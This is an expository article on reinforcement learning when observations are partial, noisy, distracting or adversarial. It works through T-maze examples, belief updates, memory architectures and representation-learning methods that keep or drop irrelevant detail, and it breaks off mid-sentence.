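# Reinforcement learning when observations mislead or distract

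## How an agent learns from observations, and how observations mislead it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment to collect as much reward as it can. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings, and chooses an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward and a new observation. Classical theory assumes that the observation contains everything the agent needs to choose well, but in practice it often does not. A robot's camera may show only one side of a room, and the picture may be full of movement irrelevant to the robot's task. Some features of an observation correlate with success only by coincidence, and some observations come from a person who wants the agent to fail.

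### States, returns and values

The true state of an environment is the set of variables that determine what happens next and what reward follows. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes this state directly. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines an MDP by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so an agent that knows the current state gains nothing by remembering how it got there.

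A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the return is the sum of rewards that follow from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner.

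The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. The Q-function makes the same estimate for a state and an action together: Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. An agent that knew Q* could act perfectly by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

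All of this assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption and adds a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation in each true state. Many states may produce the same observation. For example, a picture of a door could come from a dozen places in a building, and the best action may differ in each. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the consequence formally. The current observation and action are no longer enough to predict the next observation and reward, and the earlier history improves the prediction. A memoryless policy, which chooses actions from the current observation alone, can therefore do worse than a history-dependent policy, which may use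 all past observations and actions.

### How agents learn, and what they assume

Four learning methods recur throughout the research on misleading observations.

- Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s, a) after each step towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), adjusts the policy directly and clips its objective to remove the incentive for large changes in a single update.
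- SAC (soft actor-critic), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*, learns from stored experience and maximizes reward while keeping the agent's actions as random as possible.
- Dreamer, first described in *Dream to Control* (2019), learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences of events that the model generates.

A world model is a learned model of the environment that an agent can use to predict what its actions would do without taking them. The third version of Dreamer (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*) outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration.

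In a small environment, Q-learning can keep a table with one entry per state and action. Tables grow exponentially with the number of variables, so they are impractical for images. Researchers instead use function approximation, usually with a neural network that computes the values or the policy from the input. Unlike a table, a network generalizes, so what it learns from one observation changes its output for similar ones. This generalization causes much of the trouble with misleading observations, because two images can look alike but call for different actions, or look quite different but mean the same thing.

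Most such networks contain an encoder, a learned function that turns an observation (or a history of them) into a more compact internal representation. In the SAC-based agents that Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, the policy and the Q-function share one encoder. If the encoder discards something the task requires, neither can recover it.

Many functions can fit the same experience, so what a network learns also depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into it before it sees any data. One common example is frame stacking, where the designer gives the agent the last few images instead of just one. This builds in the assumption that whatever matters happened recently, which works well for estimating the speed of a ball but fails when the relevant event happened before the earliest image in the stack.

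### The T-maze

A simple maze shows how that failure comes about. In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), Bakker tested agents in a corridor that ends in a T-junction. A "road sign" in the starting cell shows whether the goal lies north or south of the junction, and the goal's position changes at random between episodes. The agent must walk down the corridor and then turn. The reward is 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong turn or for standing still. Each observation is three binary digits: 011 or 110 at the start, depending on the sign; 101 everywhere in the corridor; and 010 at the junction.

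The environment has far more true states than observations. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) count 102 true states before the episode ends for a corridor of length 50, because each position has two versions, one for each location of the reward. Bakker's coding has four observations for all of them.

If a Q-learning agent stores one number for each observation and action, its estimates for going north and going south at the junction both settle around 1.95, because half of the turns in each direction earn 4 and half earn −0.1. These averages are correct, but they don't help the agent choose, because the junction looks the same in both kinds of episode. The best memoryless policy averages 1.95 at the junction, while a policy that remembers the sign earns 4.

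Agents have difficulty learning to remember observations over many steps. Bakker's agent used an LSTM, a recurrent neural network with gated memory cells. It learned the task in all ten runs for corridors of up to 50 cells, but its success rate declined in longer ones. A simpler recurrent network and a table with one extra memory bit began to fail in shorter corridors. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) rescaled the rewards so that a perfect agent earns 1.0 and the best memoryless one earns 0.5. Their LSTM agents fell below 0.5 once the task required memory over 250 steps. Agents with a Transformer, a network that can draw directly on any input within a long window, still solved the task at 1,500 steps.

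Ni and colleagues then moved the sign one cell to the left of the start, so that the agent had to step left to read it. Both kinds of agent now failed at 250 steps. Memory cannot have been the obstacle for the Transformer agents, which had just shown that they had plenty. Stepping left brings no benefit until the very end of the episode, and the agents did not learn to connect the two. They therefore never learned to look for the sign, and could not benefit from it even though it was perfectly reliable.

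The maze is artificial, but the gap between 1.95 and 4 has a single cause. Tao and colleagues studied a popular set of benchmarks that hide positions or velocities from simulated robots. They found that recurrent agents with incomplete observations did better, more often than not, than memoryless agents with complete ones, so scores on those tasks seem to depend on much besides missing information. Researchers still build on the T-maze, partly because it isolates one cause. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, chains many T-mazes together, each with its own sign, so that an agent that keeps relying on an old sign makes mistakes.

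### Four variations

Suppose the sign is wrong in one episode out of five. An agent that remembers and follows it averages 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 3.18, and no policy can do better, because nothing else in the maze indicates which way to turn. At best, the agent can hold a belief, meaning probabilities over the true states given its history. If the maze had three such signs with independent errors, a majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time and raise the average to about 3.57, so remembering all three would recover part of the reward lost to the noise. A sign that is wrong half the time gives no information, but more regular errors do less harm. An agent can learn to turn the opposite way from a sign that is wrong four times out of five, which makes that sign as useful as one that is right four times out of five.

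If the sign is reliable again but a light flickers in the corridor, the light is a distractor, a part of the observation that has no bearing on the task. Bakker ran almost this experiment by replacing the first and last digits of the corridor observation with new random numbers at every step. The middle digit stayed at 0, so the noise could never be mistaken for a sign. The noise hardly affected the two recurrent networks, but the table-based agent did much worse. That agent divided each input into three ranges, so the corridor went from one entry in its table to nine, and it had to learn about each one separately.

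Some distractors, called exogenous noise, follow their own dynamics, unaffected by the agent's actions. Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drift in a random walk and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, the network's memory came to hold less information about the drifting variables and more about the maze. In a second task, a walk over hilly terrain, agents took longer to reach the best policy when there were more irrelevant variables. Even successful agents may retain some irrelevant information. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a T-maze in which the agent learns by imitating an expert, and the first observation shows the sign together with a meaningless texture. Most of the agents that met the paper's standard for remembering a two-way sign carried exactly one bit down the corridor, which is all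 the sign contains, but several carried up to half a bit more.

These distractors were unrelated to the reward. The problem is harder if the training maze has a red wall at the junction whenever the goal is north and a blue one whenever it is south. The agent can then earn the full 4 without any memory, and it will probably learn to do so, since reading a colour on the spot is much easier than remembering a sign through 50 identical cells. In a new maze with randomly painted walls, an agent that learned this colour rule averages 1.95. If the colours are reversed, it loses 0.1 every time. Its training returns don't reveal this weakness. The same problem can occur when the match is imperfect. If the colour agrees with the goal in 95% of training episodes, the colour rule averages 3.795, and the agent can gain only another 0.205 by learning to use the sign.

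Finally, suppose the sign is chosen by an adversary, someone who picks all or part of the observation to change what the agent does or learns. An agent that learned to trust the sign in training now makes the wrong turn in every episode. Learning to reverse the sign worked when the errors were regular, but it does not help here because the adversary can respond by leaving the sign unchanged. Against an unrestricted adversary, the most an agent can guarantee itself is 1.95, by ignoring the sign. Formal models usually restrict the adversary. In a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), for example, the adversary can replace the observed state only with another from an allowed set, and the true state does not change.

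A corrupted reward is a different problem from a misleading observation. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that observes the state correctly but receives a reward that may differ from the true one, so it can know exactly what state it is in and still learn to pursue the wrong thing. When an observation is misleading, the reward is correct but the agent is mistaken about the state of the world.

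### Three questions about a bad observation

These problems differ in whether the agent still has access to the truth, whether an adversary causes them, and whether they occur during or after training.

| Maze | Is the truth still there? | Source | When the trouble comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | At the start, but not at the junction | Indifferent | During and after training |
| Sign wrong one time in five | Only in part | Indifferent | During and after training |
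| Flickering light | Yes, among irrelevant detail | Indifferent | Mostly during training |
| Wall colour | Yes, beside an easier substitute | Indifferent | Begins in training, appears afterwards |
| Adversary's sign | Not if the adversary can swap the sign freely | Hostile | After training, or during it if the adversary has access |

How well any learner can do is limited by what its observations reveal about the true state. When the current observation determines the true state, a perfect encoder exists, and the difficulty is finding it. Luo and colleagues study this setting with the exogenous block MDP (Ex-BMDP), a model that mixes the part of the state the task depends on with exogenous noise. When only the history determines the true state, the agent also needs memory. When even the history doesn't determine it, as with the unreliable sign, a better encoder or a longer memory cannot bring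 the agent back to 4.

An adversary changes what counts as a good policy. Observations that are merely unreliable are wrong at the same rate whatever the agent does, so past averages are a fair guide and the agent should maximize its expected return. An adversary can pick the cases in which the agent is weakest. A policy with an excellent average return may then be a poor choice, so the worst case becomes the natural thing to measure.

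*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who poison the data during training from those who craft deceptive inputs for a trained system. Observations can also mislead or distract without an attacker, either during training or afterwards. Luo and colleagues test agents both on the kinds of distractor they saw in training and on new kinds. They criticize earlier studies for testing mostly on new ones, which confuses the ability to filter out noise with the ability to generalize to unfamiliar noise. In the painted wall example, an agent that relies on the colour gets a perfect score until somebody repaints the maze, so the two abilities need separate tests.

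## What limited memory costs when observations are ambiguous or wrong

At the junction of the T-maze, the agent receives the same three digits whether the goal lies north or south. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, named this problem perceptual aliasing, meaning that one internal representation stands for several states of the world. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (1992) gives the example of a robot that can only see forward and has to decide whether to back up. The right answer depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it.

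Whitehead and Ballard write that aliasing "can be a blessing or a curse". Merging states saves a great deal of learning if the agent has the same prospects in all of them. Their main example shows that having the same best action in all of them is not enough.

### Two cells that look alike

The example is a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with a goal at the right end. Reaching the goal earns 5,000 and the discount factor γ is 0.8, so the true values of cells 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 are 5,000, 4,000, 3,200, 2,560 and 2,048. Cells 2 and 5 look alike, but the agent should go right in every cell, so it doesn't need memory.

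Q-learning still abandons this policy. If the agent starts out going right and passes through each cell once per trial, its estimate for the shared observation settles between the two true values, at about 2,688. Cell 4 leads to that observation, so its estimate is 0.8 × 2,688, or about 2,151. In cell 3, the agent compares 2,151 on its right with an apparent 2,688 on its left, so it turns back to cell 2, five steps from the goal. Once it stops reaching cell 5, the inflated estimate falls and going right looks best again. The cycle then restarts, so the agent keeps switching policies and never converges on one.

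Whitehead and Ballard's remedy was to let the agent look around. In a simulated block-stacking task, it takes four extra looks before each move and acts on the most promising view. If a view's value turns out to be an overestimate, the algorithm resets it to zero. This assumes that the world is deterministic and that every state has at least one unambiguous view. In a random world, even a correct estimate sometimes exceeds the outcome, so the algorithm would discard good views along with bad ones. The second assumption fails at the T-maze's junction, where every view is ambiguous.

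### Acting without memory

In the corridor, a good memoryless policy exists but the agent fails to keep it. Some other environments have no good memoryless policy. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) describe one such environment in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. It has two actions and two states that look identical. Each state has a different right action, which gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is.

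| Policy | Return | With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the state | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Alternates between the actions, at worst | −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |
| Tosses a fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the same action, at best | R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |

An agent that always takes the same action is right at most once, because it then stays in the state where that action is wrong. Choosing either action with equal probability lets the agent leave that state, so random choice beats both deterministic memoryless rules whenever γ is above 0.5. Alternating between the actions does far better and requires only one bit of memory, to store the agent's last action.

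Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can reduce an agent's return by an arbitrarily large amount, which they prove by raising R. The size of this loss is partly a matter of units, since doubling every reward doubles the loss. But the loss also grows when future rewards count for more. At γ = 0.99, the informed agent earns 100, while an agent making the best fixed choice earns −98.

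Randomness doesn't help in the T-maze, where every memoryless way of choosing between north and south averages 1.95. The agent makes that choice only once per episode, so it can't get stuck repeating a mistake that randomness would help it escape.

### Working out what to believe

An agent with memory can do better by keeping a belief. Suppose it assigns probability b(s) to each true state s and then takes action a. Before it sees anything new, its probability of being in state s′ is the sum over s of T(s′ | s, a) b(s), where T is the transition function. Then observation o arrives, which has probability O(o | s′) in state s′. Bayes' rule combines the two:

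b′(s′) = O(o | s′) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The denominator is the same expression summed over all s′, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The updated belief contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the future, so an agent that chooses actions from its belief loses nothing by forgetting the history. Demir (2021), in *Learning What to Memorize*, traces the idea to a 1965 paper by Åström and notes that its main requirement is for the agent to already know the set of states and the transition function.

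In the T-maze, the agent needs a belief only about the side on which the goal lies. It begins with 0.5 for each. Suppose that the sign is wrong 30% of the time and that it shows north. Then

P(north) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7.

Each corridor cell looks the same in both versions of the maze, so the update multiplies both probabilities by the same number and the belief stays at 0.7 until the junction. An agent that remembers one reading turns the correct way in 70% of episodes and earns an average reward of 2.77, compared with 50% and 1.95 for an agent with no memory.

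Each reading of north multiplies the odds in favour of north by 7/3, and each reading of south divides them by 7/3. With three independent signs, the best policy is to follow the majority, which is right when all three signs are correct (probability 0.343) or exactly two are (0.441). This gives a success rate of 78.4% and an average of 3.11. A second reading without a third doesn't improve the success rate, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. The agent only needs to store the number of norths minus the number of souths, not the individual readings. Extra readings help only if their errors are independent, so looking three times at the same badly painted sign leaves the agent at 70%.

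For a sign with error rate e, the best success rate after one reading is the larger of e and 1 − e. A sign that is always wrong is therefore as useful as a perfect one. If the sign is wrong half the time, each reading multiplies the odds by 1, so taking more readings never changes the belief.

All of this depends on knowing the sign's error rate. An agent that assumes an error rate of 30% when the true rate is 70% will follow the sign and succeed in only 30% of episodes, which is worse than having no memory. An adversary who controls the sign can cause this deliberately.

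### When a short window is enough

The simplest memory is a window that holds the last k observations, as in frame stacking. If the junction comes 50 moves after the sign, the window must hold at least 51 observations to include the sign. With a perfect sign, a window one observation shorter lowers the average from 4 to 1.95. Very long windows are hard to learn from because the number of possible windows grows exponentially with k. Distractors increase this number much further. The T-maze in *AGaLiTe* (2023) has corridors of up to 200 cells and 16-bit observations: two bits for the sign, eight for the agent's position and six that change at random at every step. The random bits alone give each cell 64 different appearances, and they give ten consecutive cells more than a billion billion.

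A short window is sometimes sufficient, and Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, give a condition for it, which they call observability. Take any two beliefs b and b′ about the current state. If they differ by some amount, the observations they predict must differ by at least a fixed fraction κ of that amount:

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ κ‖b − b′‖₁

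Here O is a matrix with one row per state, listing the probability of each observation, and the bars add up absolute differences. (The paper writes γ for κ.)

For the noisy sign, the rows are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). If two beliefs differ by d in the probability of north, they differ by −d in the probability of south, for a total absolute difference of 2d. The predicted probability of one reading then differs by 0.7d − 0.3d = 0.4d and that of the other by −0.4d, for a total of 0.8d, so κ is 0.8d/2d = 0.4. For a sign that is wrong with probability e, κ is |1 − 2e|, which is 0 if the sign is wrong half the time and 1 if it is always right or always wrong.

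Golowich and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, new observations gradually correct errors in an old belief. Suppose an agent forgets everything it has observed, assigns equal probability to every state and updates from there. After t steps, its belief differs from the correct one by at most (1 − κ⁴)ᵗS on average, where S is the number of states. With two states and κ = 0.4, the formula guarantees an average error below 0.1 after 116 readings. This worst-case bound is quite loose here, since a majority of just 15 such readings is right 95% of the time.

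The benefit is mostly computational. In general, computing a near-optimal policy is intractable even for a known POMDP, and so is finding the best memoryless policy. When κ is constant, the new algorithm's running time grows somewhat faster than a polynomial but far slower than an exponential. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) uses the same result for agents that must also learn the model.

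The condition must hold at every step, but it fails in the corridor of the ordinary T-maze, which looks the same wherever the goal is. There κ is 0, so the theorem offers no guarantee for a short window. If each cell had its own noisy sign and the agent could read its position, κ would be 0.4 throughout. A designer can sometimes arrange this. Golowich and colleagues point out that an environment's dynamics are often fixed, but adding or improving sensors may be possible.

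### Learning what to keep

When the important observation is far in the past, the agent needs a memory that keeps some things and drops others, which recurrent networks can learn. Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much information about the correct belief a network's memory contained. They found that it rose along with the return during training, although they had not trained the network to represent beliefs. The LSTM lagged behind other recurrent networks on both measures in a 50-cell maze, and so did the GRU, a simpler gated network, when the maze had 100 cells. In a 50-cell maze with random disturbances, networks whose units were designed to hold one of two stable values were among the best. That design suits the task, since the agent has to remember a sign with two possible messages.

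Agents that must remember more are harder to train. In the imitation experiments of *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, agents reliably kept a one-bit cue over 20 cells, and between three and six runs out of eight still kept it at 40 to 80 cells. With a two-bit cue, the number of successful runs fell from six at 5 cells to four at 10, one at 20 and none at 40 or 80. All the successful two-bit agents stored exactly two bits and nothing about the irrelevant texture. The surplus information mentioned earlier appeared only in agents with the easier one-bit cue.

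Sometimes the agent must also discard old information. One version of the chained mazes in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* has corridors of random length, so a window long enough to cover the longest corridor will often contain several outdated signs from short ones.

Another approach gives the agent an external memory and lets it learn when to change that memory. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) added actions that set or clear a memory bit, and included the bit in the next observation. In one task, a cart has to fetch a load and bring it back but can't see whether it is loaded. One bit of memory is enough to solve the task. They compared SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that learns from the action the agent actually takes next, with VAPS, which adjusts the policy directly. Over 50 runs of 1,000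 trials, both usually found the shortest route, which takes nine steps. When the researchers added a second loading point that ruined the trip, only VAPS consistently came close to the best policy. SARSA penalized every action on a failed trip equally, while VAPS gave larger penalties to unlikely actions, such as an exploratory wrong turn.

Later attempts with more bits of memory did poorly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The Act of Remembering*, identify two causes. The number of possible writing actions doubles with each bit, and the agent can write things that aren't true. In their test environment, the agent has to move up to reach a cookie, but an invisible force turns nine out of ten upward moves into downward ones until the agent presses a button. A bit could record whether the force is off. But if the agent sets the bit before pressing the button, its next observation,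 which includes the bit, misleadingly resembles one that usually comes shortly before a reward, so one-step learning credits the false entry.

Toro Icarte and colleagues restrict what the agent can write to memory. At each step it may either push the current observation into a buffer with k slots or leave the buffer alone, so it can't record anything that never happened. In two hallway tasks, agents with a six-slot buffer succeeded, while LSTM agents did no better than random. In two grid worlds, three-slot buffers worked in every run, while about half of the LSTM runs ended in poor policies. Training on ordinary processors was also faster with the buffers, by between 6% and nearly tenfold. They also show that an agent can settle on a poor policy even when its memory is large enough for the best one.

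A buffer with few slots is vulnerable to distractors because each useless entry pushes out an older one. Demir addressed this with an intrinsic reward for keeping rare observations, assuming that these are informative in an ambiguous environment. In a branching maze where the first two observations show which turns to take, Demir's agent averaged 9.86 in its final episodes, close to the best possible, while a fixed window and two LSTM methods learned nothing useful.

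Random distractors, which Demir's mazes did not include, would undermine the assumption. In a plain 50-cell T-maze, about 96% of observations are of the corridor, so the bonus is 0.04 for storing a corridor observation and 0.99 for storing the sign. If each observation also contained six random bits, every version of the corridor observation would be rare, and the bonuses would be 0.985 and 0.9998. The agent would then gain almost as much from storing a corridor observation as from storing the sign.

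The comparisons with LSTMs seem to show that small, restricted memories are easier to train, but not that LSTMs can't do these tasks. Demir left most settings of the LSTM methods at their defaults, and Bakker's LSTM had learned a 50-cell T-maze two decades earlier.

### Finding out whether memory is missing

A designer often doesn't know whether an agent is failing for lack of memory or for some other reason. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) proposes a test that requires no knowledge of the true states. The test uses TD(λ), a family of methods for estimating values. With λ = 0, the estimate for an observation comes from the next reward plus the estimate for the next observation. With λ = 1, it comes from the full return that followed. The λ-discrepancy measures how much the Q-functions produced by two settings of λ differ.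 If observations reveal the true state, the two Q-functions agree.

In the T-maze, the two estimates can differ. Suppose a memoryless agent always turns north, and ignore discounting. The full returns after the sign are 4 when it shows north and −0.1 when it shows south. With λ = 0, both signs get a value of 1.95, because both lead to the same corridor observation, which has that estimate. The difference of 2.05 reveals that the corridor observation omits relevant information. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at the junction, the full returns also average 1.95 after either sign, and the discrepancy disappears. The paper proves that small changes to such a policy will almost surely restore the discrepancy. For example, turning north 60% of the time gives average full returns of 2.36 after a north sign and 1.54 after a south sign, while the λ = 0 estimate remains 1.95 for both.

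The discrepancy can also serve as a training signal. The agent learns two value estimates with different λ, and a penalty on the gap between them trains its memory to keep information that makes them agree. Tao and colleagues added this penalty to a recurrent PPO agent and compared it with plain recurrent PPO and with Transformer-XL, a Transformer that carries information over from earlier segments.

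Their benchmark, POBAX, consists of tasks they call memory-improvable, meaning that agents with more information about the state outperform agents with less when other factors are roughly equal. This requirement guards against the confounded scores they had found in older benchmarks. They list eight kinds of partial observability, including noise, occlusion and uncertainty about position, and leave out two: unknown opponents, which other benchmarks cover, and pure memorization tests.

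The tasks include a 10-cell T-maze, a version of Battleship on a 10 × 10 board in which the agent sees only whether its last shot hit, and a survival game that hides the player's inventory. After tuning, each method ran with 30 random seeds per task. All three methods beat the memoryless agent but did worse than the better-informed one. Tao and colleagues left out a third maze because it was too hard for all three methods.

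The results are weaker evidence for the λ-discrepancy itself. In the T-maze and the larger of two rock-collecting tasks, the hyperparameter search selected the same λ for both estimates. Both estimates then had the same target, so the penalty can hardly have given the agent any information about hidden state.

The rock-collecting task, RockSample, is much like the noisy sign. The agent can test from a distance whether a rock is good, and the test is right with probability ½(1 + 2^(−d/D)), where d is the distance to the rock and D is the greatest distance on the map. Accuracy falls from 100% at the rock to 75% at distance D. At that distance, the majority result of three independent tests would be right 84% of the time. The better-informed agent in this task sees the latest result for every rock at each step. Tao and colleagues still trained it with a recurrent network, because that worked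 better than a memoryless one. Its lead over the memoryless agent may therefore come partly from the network and not only from the extra information.

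## Why irrelevant detail fills a learned representation

Unlike the observations in the T-maze, which contain too little, a camera image often contains everything the agent needs and a lot that it doesn't. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent walking along a path beside a pond. Only its position on the path matters for its task, but its camera also records ducks, passers-by, swaying trees and changes in the light. A good encoder would turn each image into a position and drop the rest. Several standard training methods instead produce encoders that keep irrelevant details such as the ducks, and sometimes little else.

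### The formal model

The block MDP, from *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (2019), is a POMDP with a finite set of true states, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), an observation function q(x | s) and the extra assumption that two different states never produce the same observation. A perfect decoder φ* therefore exists, which maps every observation to the state that produced it. The agent needs no memory, but it doesn't know φ*, and it may never see the same image twice.

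An exogenous block MDP (Ex-BMDP) splits the state into an endogenous state s and exogenous noise ξ, which develop separately:

T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) T(ξ′ | ξ)

The action appears only in the first factor, and the walker and the ducks don't affect each other. The starting probabilities factor in the same way, and in the usual version the reward depends only on s and a. Both parts can still be recovered from each image, so a perfect decoder for s exists here too. The model no longer applies if the two parts interact, for instance if the ducks scatter when the walker comes near.

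Suppose the path has 10 positions and the pond has 20 ducks, each either on the water or on the bank. The ducks have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible arrangements, so there are 10,485,760 combined states, but the agent only needs to tell the 10 positions apart. An agent that treats every combination as new has to learn what to do at each position more than a million times, once for each arrangement of the ducks. Efroni and colleagues call this under-abstraction. The opposite error, over-abstraction, merges states that the agent needs to keep separate.

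### Fresh noise and lasting noise

Ducks are harder to ignore than camera speckle, because speckle is new in every frame and ducks mostly stay where they were. Suppose each duck is equally likely to be in either of its two places and switches with probability 0.1 per step. Its current place then gives 0.53 bits of information about its next one, and 20 ducks give 10.6 bits. The walker's position has only 10 possible values, so it gives at most 3.3 bits. An encoder that learns to predict the next image can therefore gain more by keeping the ducks than by keeping the position. If each duck switched with probability 0.5, its current place would give no information about the next one, so keeping it would not improve the prediction.

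Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, measured how much the persistence of noise matters. They used short videos of a single moving dot, a test Sobal and colleagues (2022) devised in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. Every pixel carried noise of adjustable duration. They trained an encoder to predict its own later outputs, then checked whether a simple readout could recover the dot's position. When the noise changed with every frame, the encoder did about as well as one trained directly on the true positions. The error rose steadily as the noise lasted longer and approached the level of random guessing when the noise stayed fixed throughout each video. More or longer videos did not help. A different method, trained on real footage of a pendulum, failed in the same way.

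### Reconstructing the image

An autoencoder learns by compressing an image x into φ(x) and rebuilding it with a decoder D. Its loss is the squared difference

‖D(φ(x)) − x‖²,

which counts every pixel equally, whatever the pixel shows. Imagine a picture in which one black-or-white pixel shows the agent's state and a patch of 100 pixels, all black or all white at random, shows nothing useful. Suppose the encoder can store only one bit. The best guess for an unknown pixel is grey, which costs 0.25 on average. Storing the state leaves an error of 25, while storing the patch leaves an error of 0.25, so the best autoencoder discards the state.

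Dreamer's world model also learns by reconstruction, but it keeps distractors for a second reason as well. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, trace this to an independence assumption, that earlier observations and actions don't help predict the current image once the current latent state is known. When a video plays behind a robot, however, earlier frames do help predict the next one. The model can use them only through its latent state, so training rewards a latent state that retains information about the video, which the paper describes as an incentive to "remember everything".

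One study measured how much background detail enters a learned representation, using a task where a robot arm lifts a cube in front of one of 88 real indoor scenes. For each frame, it found the five frames from other episodes with the most similar latent states. In DreamerV3, 41% of these neighbours had the same background scene, compared with about 1% for an encoder that ignored the background. The share was 8% for VIBES, the study's own method, which does not reconstruct images.

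DreamerV3 still did well. With 10.5 million parameters, it averaged 607 at lifting the cube and 851 at turning a faucet. VIBES, with about a third as many parameters, was not significantly different on either task. A DreamerV3 with 0.7 million parameters averaged 435 and 105 on the same tasks. The larger model probably had enough capacity to represent both the scene and the task. If so, storing distractors wastes capacity but doesn't have to ruin the policy.

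Removing the decoder is not enough to fix the problem. In *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) note that simply removing pixel reconstruction makes Dreamer perform inadequately, so something else has to make the latent state informative.

### Predicting what comes next

Forward modelling trains the encoder to predict a later image instead of the current one. It maximizes the average of

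ln f(x′ | φ(x), k),

where x′ is the image k steps after x and f is the predicted probability. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this recovers the true states of a block MDP, where all the noise is fresh. In their tests on a grid world and a first-person shooting game, forward modelling tolerated some exogenous noise, but its performance fell quickly as they added more. Autoencoders gave unpredictable results.

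A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the encoder's output for the next frame rather than the pixels. This works well when the noise changes every frame, because the encoder can leave it out. Sobal and colleagues give a short proof that it can fail completely when the noise stays the same. If the encoder copies the background noise ξ and ignores the dot, its output is ξ for every frame. A predictor that repeats its input then has an error of ‖ξ − ξ‖² = 0.

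The version of JEPA in this proof has two further penalties, which stop the encoder from giving every image the same output. One requires the outputs to vary between videos, and the other requires their components to be uncorrelated. An encoder that represents only the random background satisfies both, because backgrounds differ from video to video and their pixels are independent. The total loss is then zero, its minimum, even though the representation contains nothing about the dot.

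*H-JEPA* (2026) points out a gap in this argument: a useless encoder with zero loss might be only one of many solutions, and training might not favour it. The paper strengthens the argument without assuming a particular form for the encoder or predictor. It notes that its analysis can't distinguish a distractor with predictable motion, such as a clock or a fan, from a still background.

The experiments by Sobal and colleagues agree with their proof. JEPA matched or beat reconstruction when the noise changed in every frame, but it failed when the noise was fixed, and it had similar trouble when the only distraction was a second, motionless dot. Reconstruction could still locate the moving dot with fixed noise up to 1.5 on their brightness scale, because an encoder with enough capacity can retain both the noise and the dot. JEPA's encoder only has to predict its own output, so it can drop the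 dot without increasing its loss.

### Telling real transitions from false ones

Contrastive methods train a network to recognize which observations belong together. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) presents HOMER, an algorithm that does this in four steps.

1. It collects two independent transitions, (x₁, a₁, x₁′) and (x₂, a₂, x₂′).
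2. It tosses a coin to decide whether to keep the real transition (x₁, a₁, x₁′) or build a false one, (x₁, a₁, x₂′).
3. It trains a classifier to tell real from false. The classifier sees each observation only through an encoder that assigns it to one of a limited number of abstract states.
4. It trains a separate policy to reach each abstract state, and uses these policies to explore further.

The best possible classifier depends only on how much more likely the next observation is after this particular observation and action than in the data overall. If the data contain no correlation between endogenous state and noise, this ratio in an Ex-BMDP is

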